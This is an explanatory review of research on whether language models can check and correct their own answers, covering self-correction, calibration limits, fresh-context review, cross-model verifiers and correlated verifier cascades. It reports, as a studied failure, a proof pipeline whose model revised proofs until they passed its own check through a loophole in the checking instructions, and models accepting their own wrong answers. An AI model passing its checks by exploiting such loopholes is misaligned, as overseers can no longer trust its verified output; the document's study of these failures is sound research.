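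The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary use. Every trial contains an error, so it can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The two conditions also differ in more than the error's apparent author, because a model responding to the user starts a new reply. Planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch.

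Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a similar failure with facts. Asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton", yet answer correctly when asked separately where Clinton was born. The researchers collected wrong answers that contradicted the model's own replies to separate questions, then let the model continue from each wrong answer. Three small models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers. The models were not asked to check their answers, so the result concerns spontaneous correction. It suggests that a model can use knowledge when asked specifically about a birthplace that it does not use when continuing from its answer.

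### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models often go back over their intermediate steps without being told to. In Tsui's test, their gap was close to zero and sometimes negative. Studies of their ordinary output are less favourable than this result, which suggests a large improvement in self-correction.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They found where each solution first reached an answer and compared that answer with what followed. Further reflection left the answer unchanged in more than 90% of cases. The share of cases in which it corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the output but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

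Some of that repetition is harmless, since a right answer needs no correction. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there were more errors to find. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85% to 95% of rechecks, including those of intermediate steps, confirmed the earlier work. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 repaired five answers by checking them afterward, all of which had failed because of formatting errors. Another reasoning model, QwQ, repaired none and made three correct answers wrong.

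These findings are compatible with Tsui's. Kang and colleagues start counting at the first complete answer, so they miss any errors the model corrected before it. Their training experiment suggests that these early steps matter more than the later ones. They trained two ordinary models on solutions that stated an answer either once or six times. The solutions with six statements raised accuracy by about four points more than those with one. Nearly all of that difference came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction afterwards.

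Prompting a reasoning model to reconsider can still help on some tasks. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a second attempt with a cue to reconsider raised maths accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. It raised crossword accuracy by less than half a percentage point and made practically no difference on Rush Hour puzzles, which the models almost never solved to begin with.

### Stronger models and harder problems

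The most favourable recent results come from problems whose answers can be checked against explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini Pro. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula.

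On SAT, a second look raised Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. Neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. By Zhang's formula, its accuracy rose only because it had started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

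In a varied set of reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on those that two other language models had rated easier to verify. A second look seems to help most when the model can test its answer against something in the question instead of relying on whether the answer still seems right.

Written proofs fall in between, because each step follows rules but a gap can be hard to see. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, list its faults, revise it and repeat. The system accepted a proof only if it passed the same model's check five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, and no tools, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they instead picked the best of 32 attempts. In an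 outside evaluation on a university competition, the system scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 57.7% on its own.

But the same system did badly on a set of 30 difficult olympiad-style problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 28 of them, the system's internal check gave a proof full marks five times, yet most of these proofs were completely wrong. Human experts gave the system a score of 24%.

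Huang and Yang argued that an error missed in one check might be caught in the next. If each check had an independent 30% chance of missing an error, all five checks would miss it only about once in 400 times. That calculation fails for a blind spot in the stricter sense, a kind of error that the verifier never catches, however many times it checks. Dang and colleagues found that a loophole in the checking instructions had let the proofs pass. They also suspect that repeated revision contributes, because the model keeps changing the proof until it passes the check, which can happen before the proof is correct. Their own system tests doubtful steps separately in a fresh context.

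### Using the second look as a confidence score

A system can also keep its first answer and use the second look only to decide whether to give that answer. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* with five open models of up to about eight billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then judged whether each answer was true, much as in the experiments of Kadavath and colleagues.

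Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that need no second look, because they use the probabilities that the model gives to the words of each option. LL-AVG averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so that long and short options can be compared more fairly. LL-SUM adds the logarithms up. With both scores, confidence depends on how much higher the best option scores than the rest.

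The table shows how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult questions that require knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: LL-SUM | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: self-check |
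|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC, the self-check was the best score for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA it was never the best, and TinyLlama's self-check usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. The comparison with LL-SUM isn't exact, because LL-SUM sometimes picks a different answer from the one the self-check judged.

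The difference is large in practice. If a user accepts an error rate of at most 10%, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the ARC questions with the self-check and 33% with LL-SUM. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3% with the self-check and 12% with LL-SUM.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a shaky chain of reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. A model that slips in its reasoning may not repeat the slip when it looks again. But if it has learned a misconception, the training that makes it likely to give the false answer also makes it likely to judge that answer "True". Phalod offers this as an interpretation, since the two tests differ in other ways. It also can't fully explain the results, because LL-SUM drew more useful information from the same models on TruthfulQA. Part of LL-SUM's success may come from the length of the options, since adding up the logarithms counts against longer ones.

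### Two worlds that look the same

Phalod could compare these scores only because the tests came with correct answers. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves that measuring calibration requires some such outside information. Wang calls this the "self-verification impossibility" theorem and proves it by comparing two possible worlds.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and reports 80% confidence in each. In one possible world, 800 of the answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. In another, only 500 are right, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The two worlds differ only in which answers are right. The questions and everything the model produces, including its reported confidence, are the same in both.

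Any method that estimates the gap without seeing which answers are right receives identical information in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate. The true gaps are 0 and 30 points, so an estimate of 15 is wrong by 15 points in both worlds, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 15 in at least one of them. In general, if the gaps are 0 and δ, the larger error is at least δ/2. Asking the model more questions about its answers doesn't help, because it would give the same replies in both worlds.

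Wang's headline figure, a worst error of at least 50 points, requires a 100-point gap between confidence and accuracy. That gap can occur only if the model is 100% confident and always wrong, or 0% confident and always right. At 80% confidence the largest possible gap is 80 points, so the same argument gives a worst error of at least 40.

The theorem means that a model can't establish its own calibration from its outputs alone. Kadavath and colleagues could report that their models were well calibrated because they had the correct answers to compare with the ratings. The same applies to a verifier's α and β, since a record of what it accepted and rejected doesn't show which decisions were right.

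A model's self-check may still reject most wrong answers and few right ones, even though nobody can confirm this without labels (outside information about which answers are right). Wang's own data show that confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones. For three models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95. Confidence was much less informative about the size of the calibration gap.

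The theorem also doesn't rule out a model checking its own answers to problems like SAT. The formula determines whether a proposed setting of its variables works, so there can't be two worlds with the same formula and setting but different correct verdicts. A model that carries out the check correctly produces the label itself. But the wording of a question like whether *Varghese* exists doesn't determine the answer, so the label has to come from an outside source, such as court records.

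Wang also calculates that, with randomly chosen answers, the error in the estimated gap shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. If the tester can choose which confidence levels to sample, it takes about four times as many.

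## Does it help to separate the search and the check in time?

Delay alone does not help a language model check its work, though a person who returns to a draft after a week may spot mistakes they missed before. As Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review*, a new session has no memory of earlier ones, whether a second or a year has passed. A later check can help a model only if something else also changes, such as the information it is given.

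The same model can do both the search and the check and still separate them in three ways. It can write down the test before the search starts, so that the results can't influence it. It can check the answer in a fresh context, without the conversation or search that led to it. Or it can work through the question again without seeing the candidate answer, then compare the two answers.

### Fixing the test before the search

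Medical researchers have long experience of committing to a test in advance. A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick one that came out well. By the usual statistical standard, a useless treatment has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the figure. An agent that keeps searching until a candidate passes has the same problem. Medical researchers can prevent it by declaring their main outcome in advance in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov.

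Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

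Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been able to choose the main outcome after the trial, about half of the 25 could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of registration because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for two rival explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed, and companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Fewer new heart drugs were winning approval, but Kaplan and Irvin doubt this mattered because regulators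 had already approved the treatments in these trials. They make no causal claim because they had only 55 trials.

They also counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before publication, even if the trial was already under way. Their list of start years shows that 18 of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s, 12 of them before the 1997 law that created the registry. Many of these researchers therefore declared their outcomes after their trials had begun, though perhaps before they knew the results.

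Wider studies have found smaller differences or none. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, collected 322 trials from many areas of medicine. Researchers had registered 225 of them, but only 74 no later than a month after the trial started. Trials that missed this deadline or were never registered tended to show larger benefits than comparable trials that met it. Their odds ratios, which measure the effect of treatment, were about 19% more favourable, but the margin of error just included no difference. For acupuncture, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports significant main results in 52.7% of registered trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Declaring outcomes in advance probably helps, but the fall from 57% to 8% probably overstates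 how much.

An automated verifier can also adjust its standard to fit the work it is checking. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an agent operating a computer has done what the user asked, such as buying a particular product. It scores the agent against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. When a model wrote the rubric and scored it in a single step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The researchers therefore made the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it saw any record of the agent's actions.

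In two tests against human judgements, the finished verifier accepted 1% and 8% of failed attempts, while an older verifier, WebJudge, accepted 22% and 40%. But the new verifier also rejected almost a third of successful attempts in both tests. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the improvement in agreement with people to the design of the rubric, but they changed several things about the rubric and don't report how much writing it first contributed.

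A test written in advance can't cover every case. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the right criterion depends on what the agent finds, so the system marks it as conditional and settles it later. An agent may also do something that no criterion covers, such as adding an unwanted item to the basket. The verifier makes a separate pass over the record to catch such side effects. FineVerify, described in a later section, uses fixed sub-questions in a similar way.

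### Defending an early mistake

Fixing the test in advance keeps the results from influencing it, but the model may still have its own earlier work in view when it judges them. A model tends to continue in a way that fits what it has already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Such questions take several steps to work out, but both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 about 17%.

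In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a new session, the researchers asked whether 13 is a factor of 9677, and GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. Across all three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Both models could therefore recognise most of the errors they had made to support an answer they had already given.

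In the terms used earlier, α was about 13% for GPT-4 and 33% for ChatGPT. Every claim the models checked was false, so the experiment doesn't measure β, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

The errors became much rarer when the researchers told the models to think step by step before answering. Both models then answered all the senator questions correctly and missed at most about 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions. Today's reasoning models work through a problem before answering by default, so they should be less likely to commit to an answer in their first word.

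One error can still lead to another later in an answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim if their previous claim was also unsupported. The risk was 1.28 times as high in the smallest model and 2.85 times as high in the largest, an eight-billion-parameter model. Some of this happens because a model knows little about certain topics. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios were only 1.08 and 1.71, and even these may partly reflect uneven knowledge of some topics.

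### Answering check questions without the draft

If a model can reject a claim when asked about it separately, a system can put such questions to it routinely. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
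2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers these questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers. Trump stays on the list, and Clinton and Bloomberg come off.

The researchers varied what the model could see while it answered the questions. In the joint version, a single prompt covers both the questions and the answers, so the model can still see the draft. In the two-step version, the model answers from a new prompt that contains only the questions. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt. A version called factor+revise adds a step that explicitly compares each answer with the draft.

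The table shows results for Llama 65B without access to search. The list figures are precision (the share of listed items that were right), and the biography figures are scores out of 100 from an automatic fact-checker.

| Version | Easier lists | Harder lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint (draft in view) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
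| Factored (draft hidden) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

The questions helped even when the draft was in the model's context, partly because models handle a narrow question better than a long list. On the easier lists, only about 17% of the names in the draft were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Hiding the draft helped further. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model tends to repeat false statements in its context.

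The evidence for that further gain is weaker. Each list test had only about 55 questions, and on the easier lists the factored version did worse than the two-step version, although both hide the draft. In another test, on short factual questions with several answers, precision was 0.50 whether or not the model could see the draft. The largest gain on biographies came from the explicit comparison, which requires the model to see the draft again, so the draft only needs to be hidden while the model collects its evidence.

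Most of the improvement came from removing names. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. If the model had only deleted names, it would have kept about 23% of the wrong ones (α ≈ 0.23) and 64% of the right ones (β ≈ 0.64).

The wording of the questions also mattered. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the suspect answer, unlike the open question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" With the draft hidden, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 on the harder lists, compared with 0.19 for yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a yes/no question whether the fact in it was right or wrong. Schwartz's question about whether *Varghese* was a real case was also a yes/no question.

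The model still answers the verification questions from its own memory, no matter how they are worded. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that Chain-of-Verification can therefore confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data.

### Reviewing the whole answer in a new session

A simpler approach is to give the finished answer to the same model in a new session. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with software repairs in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model wrote a patch for a reported fault and rated how correct it was, and the researchers ran the software's tests to see whether the patch worked. When the model rated its patches in a new session, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning a working patch almost always got a higher rating than a failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating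 was a follow-up in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The main change was that failing patches got higher ratings.

The position of a patch in the conversation affected a model's ratings much more than telling the model that it had written the patch, which made little difference. Similarly, Xiao and Yu found that a dead-end search history misled models whether or not they described it as the model's own. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

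The loss of accuracy also largely disappeared when a model rated another model's patches, even if they appeared in the conversation as its own. A developer who tests a verifier only on ready-made examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

Song's experiment gives weaker support for starting a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works, divided equally among code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every work three times under each of four conditions. In the table, the F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

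| What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and an earlier review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition. The new session's only statistically significant advantage was over a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper had called that lead clear, based on the first of the three runs. In the latest version, Song withdrew the claim and excluded one run of the single review because its records may not have been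 raw model output.

Even the result that held up is hard to interpret, because the model reviewed the Korean works in English in new sessions but in Korean in the original conversation. The experiment also used planted errors rather than the reviewer's own, so it can't show whether a new session helps a model notice its own misconceptions. The findings support only the modest advice that anyone who wants a second review should run it in a new session.

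### Errors that survive a fresh start

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that can read images, each with roughly four to eight billion parameters, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context, which contained the image, the question and the answer but not the earlier exchange. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

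The models accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of β and 1 − α, for which 50% means that a check adds no information. The models averaged about 55%, which implies a β of about 0.81. By the odds formula given earlier, acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 0.81/0.71, or about 1.15. In one of the paper's samples, 41% of the answers were right. If a verifier with these rates checked them, about 45% of the answers it accepted would be right.

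To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. This gave 122,364 judgements. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the model had produced it. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between about 70% and 90% of its own.

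The models also favoured their own right answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, though it varied a good deal between models. A general preference for their own output therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Jin and colleagues suggest shared blind spots or a recognisable style of answer as possible causes, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

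The researchers then hid the candidate as well and had each model answer the question again from the image. In 79.0% of cases, the second attempt gave the same error or one compatible with it. If seeing the wrong answer had caused the false acceptances, the second attempt should have come out differently more often. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of second attempts repeated the error, 16.0% gave a different or unclear answer, and 8.3% were right. Comparing the two attempts was a worse check than asking the model directly, because the comparison accepted about 90% of wrong answers.

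This is very different from the result for snowballing errors, where GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims in a new session. GPT-4 had made those claims to defend an earlier answer, so a new session removed the reason for them. The image models had probably misread the image, and a new session did not change how they read it. Starting a new session removes the influence of the earlier answer, but the model still has the same knowledge and abilities and often repeats its mistake.

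The 71% figure may not hold for larger models or other tasks. In a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### Testing the difference between two answers

For some of the questions, the researchers also marked the relevant part of the image to direct the models' attention to it, but the models were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 7.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but also 6.4 points fewer right ones.

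Jin and colleagues concluded that the model needs a test that would give different results for the candidate and a rival answer. Their fix, MirageCheck, applies such a test to answers the model has already accepted. Its three stages, Contrast, Measure and Bind, all use the same model.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the patient's right lung, and the letter L marks the patient's left side. The model answers "left" when asked which lung is affected, and it accepts that answer the first time it checks.

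- **Contrast.** In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time gives "right". It then receives both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart: "Is the white area on the side marked L or on the other side?"
- **Measure.** In another fresh context, the model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It reports that the white area is on the side without the L. The system stores this observation so that nothing can alter it later.
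- **Bind.** The model receives the stored observation and the two answers in random order, with no sign of which came first. It picks "right" as the answer that the observation supports. Because the original answer was "left", the system withdraws its acceptance.

The second answer only helps to decide what to look for and does not count as a vote. If the observation had supported "left", the original acceptance would have stood.

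MirageCheck reduced false acceptance to an average of 39.5%. The best existing alternative, in which the model describes what it sees before it sees the candidate, averaged 58.9%. Another table in the paper gives the gap as 14.6 percentage points instead of 19.4. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers, so balanced accuracy rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%. These figures imply that β, the share of right answers accepted, was about 0.62. If 41% of answers were right to begin with, about 48% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

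MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but the extra calls don't explain the gain. In a smaller comparison, a majority vote among nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%.

In this experiment, choosing a test that could tell the answers apart reduced false acceptance much more than hiding the answers did. On one set of questions, leaving out the Contrast stage, where that test is chosen, raised false acceptance by 19 percentage points, from 53% to 72%. Letting the model see both answers during the Measure stage raised it by 3 points. Revealing the original answer during the Bind stage raised it by about 1 point, which could be chance.

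The researchers also used the verdicts as feedback, letting each model revise its answer over five rounds. With ordinary checks, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy overall.

One reason may be that the same model still has to make the observation and draw the right conclusion from it. In another experiment, five of the models judged statements about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were right in 48% of attempts without help, and in only 57% when the researchers gave them the exact coordinate that settled the question.

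## Does it help to give the check to a different model, or to several?

In the medical-image experiment, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. A different model should avoid that problem, and in some experiments it catches more errors. But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so each added verifier usually helps less than it would if its mistakes were independent.

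### Measuring what a check adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares self-verification with checks by other models. The researchers tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and questions that need factual knowledge. One model proposed an answer, and a verifier reasoned about it and labelled it correct or incorrect. The verifier was the same model, another from its family (such as a larger version of Qwen3), or one from a different family. The main comparison used 21 of the models, all of which had further training after pretraining.

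They scored each pairing by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the generator

In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the generator was right 60% of the time and the accepted answers were right 82% of the time, so the gain was 22 points. A system that kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer would gain this much on average. If we substitute the formula for precision, the gain becomes

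π(1 − π)(β − α) / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

The gain is zero when α equals β and negative when α is larger. A verifier can have high accuracy without a positive gain. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 95% accurate but has a gain of zero.

The researchers also ran the retries for 144 pairings. The measured gains matched the formula more closely when the limit was ten attempts than when it was three.

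Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. More accurate models were generally more accurate verifiers too. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers than less accurate models did when checking their own or their family's answers, and a slightly smaller share when checking another family's.

### Why strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves

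One explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their answers. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from checking themselves. So a wrong answer from Qwen3 has often passed the model's own check before the separate check begins. The phrases don't show how thorough that first check was, and the studies of reflection found that many such rechecks merely repeat the answer.

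The verifier may also favor solutions that resemble its own. The more similar two models' solutions were, as measured with a program that turns text into lists of numbers, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. In the 108 pairings of models from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

The researchers also compared Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason. This training raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 35 points on average, but it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification. They gained more from checking answers from other model families.

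Part of this contrast is arithmetic, however, because verifier gain can't exceed the generator's error rate. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking itself, but it could add up to 60 points by checking a model that is right 40% of the time. The strong models in this study checked many weaker ones, so they could add more there than by checking themselves. This limit doesn't explain why they accepted more of their own errors, though a strong model's few remaining errors may be hard for any verifier to spot.

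The results therefore support using a different model as the verifier, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the verifier being different and how much from it being stronger. If the verifier is much stronger than the generator, it may be better to have the verifier answer the question.

### One model drafts and another reviews

Microsoft sells a product that divides the work this way. In March 2026 it added two features, Critique and Council, to Researcher, the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent that searches for information and writes reports. With Critique, one model plans the research, searches and writes a draft, and a second model reviews it. According to a Microsoft help page, the first model is OpenAI's GPT and the second is Anthropic's Claude.

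The reviewer looks for unreliable sources, gaps in coverage and claims without a precise citation. It then revises the draft instead of accepting or rejecting it, so it can introduce errors as well as remove them.

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the reports against a list of criteria for each task, and the company averaged five runs. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the blog post that announced the features, gives these gains over Researcher with a single model:

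| Dimension | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 |
| Presentation quality | 3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 |

Citation quality improved less, and Microsoft attributes most of that improvement to better use of the sources the draft already had. All four gains were statistically significant, as were the overall gains in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions and "Needle-in-a-Haystack" questions, where scores varied widely. The post also reports a 7-point lead over Perplexity Deep Research, but comparing two different products doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution.

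The company ran this evaluation itself, comparing a reviewed draft with an unreviewed one. It reports no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft under the same instructions, so the gain could come from having a second pass, from the detailed review instructions, or from using a different model. The comparison also doesn't include Claude doing the whole task. If Claude would have written a better report by itself, some of the improvement may come from its writing rather than its checking.

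Independent researchers have since tested this kind of review, though not Critique itself. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) examines systems in which one model reads another's full answer and writes the final one. It compares the result with the answer the stronger of the two models gives alone, and with an answer chosen from several independent ones using the same number of model calls. The review seldom did better than the stronger model alone. A developer who compares the system only with the model that wrote the draft could easily miss that.

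Microsoft's Council runs GPT and Claude on the same question at the same time and keeps both full reports. Another model then summarises where they agree and differ. If the reports disagree, the user knows that at least one needs checking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reports are right the more often the two models make the same mistake.

### Why repeated checks add less and less

A system can also run several checks and accept an answer only if it passes all of them, as Huang and Yang's system did with its mathematical proofs. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what the extra checks add.

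The simplest case assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer (β = 1) and that each check has the same independent chance, α, of accepting a wrong one. A wrong answer then passes *k* checks with probability αᵏ, and

precision = π / (π + (1 − π)αᵏ)

If half of the candidates are correct and α is 0.3, one check raises precision from 50% to 76.9%. Each further check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so five checks raise precision to 99.8%.

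But some errors are more convincing than others. Imagine 100 wrong answers, of which 20 are convincing and pass any given check 90% of the time, while the other 80 pass 15% of the time. On average, 30 pass the first check, just as before: 18 convincing ones and 12 others. Of those 30, about 18 also pass the second check: 16 convincing ones and 2 others. The same verifier's false acceptance rate has therefore doubled, from 30% on the first check to 60% on the second.

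After five checks, about 12 of the 100 errors are left, and nearly all of them are convincing. If every error had the same 30% chance of passing each check, we would expect fewer than one to remain. Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so those left for later checks are mostly convincing ones that the verifier has already accepted.

To allow for this, Han gives each wrong answer its own α and replaces αᵏ in the formula with the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. For two checks, the average is

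(average α)² + variance of α

The variance measures how much α differs from one error to another. It also determines the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer:

ρ = variance of α / (average α × (1 − average α))

The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally convincing, and 1 if each error either passes every check or fails every one. With an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.063. Two checks then both accept 0.09 + 0.063 = 15.3% of wrong answers, compared with 9% for independent checks.

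For more than two checks, the result depends on how α is distributed across the errors. Han uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The table assumes that half of the candidates are correct before any checks. The last column, which follows from Han's formula, gives the share of wrong answers that pass the last check, out of those that reach it.

| Number of checks | Precision if checks were independent | Precision with correlation of 0.3 | False acceptance at the last check |
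|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share a developer would expect if they assumed the checks were independent. Extra checks still help, but slowly. An additional independent check would remove about 70% of the remaining errors, while in this example, once there are many checks, it takes about two more to remove that share.

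### Blind spots and harmful checks

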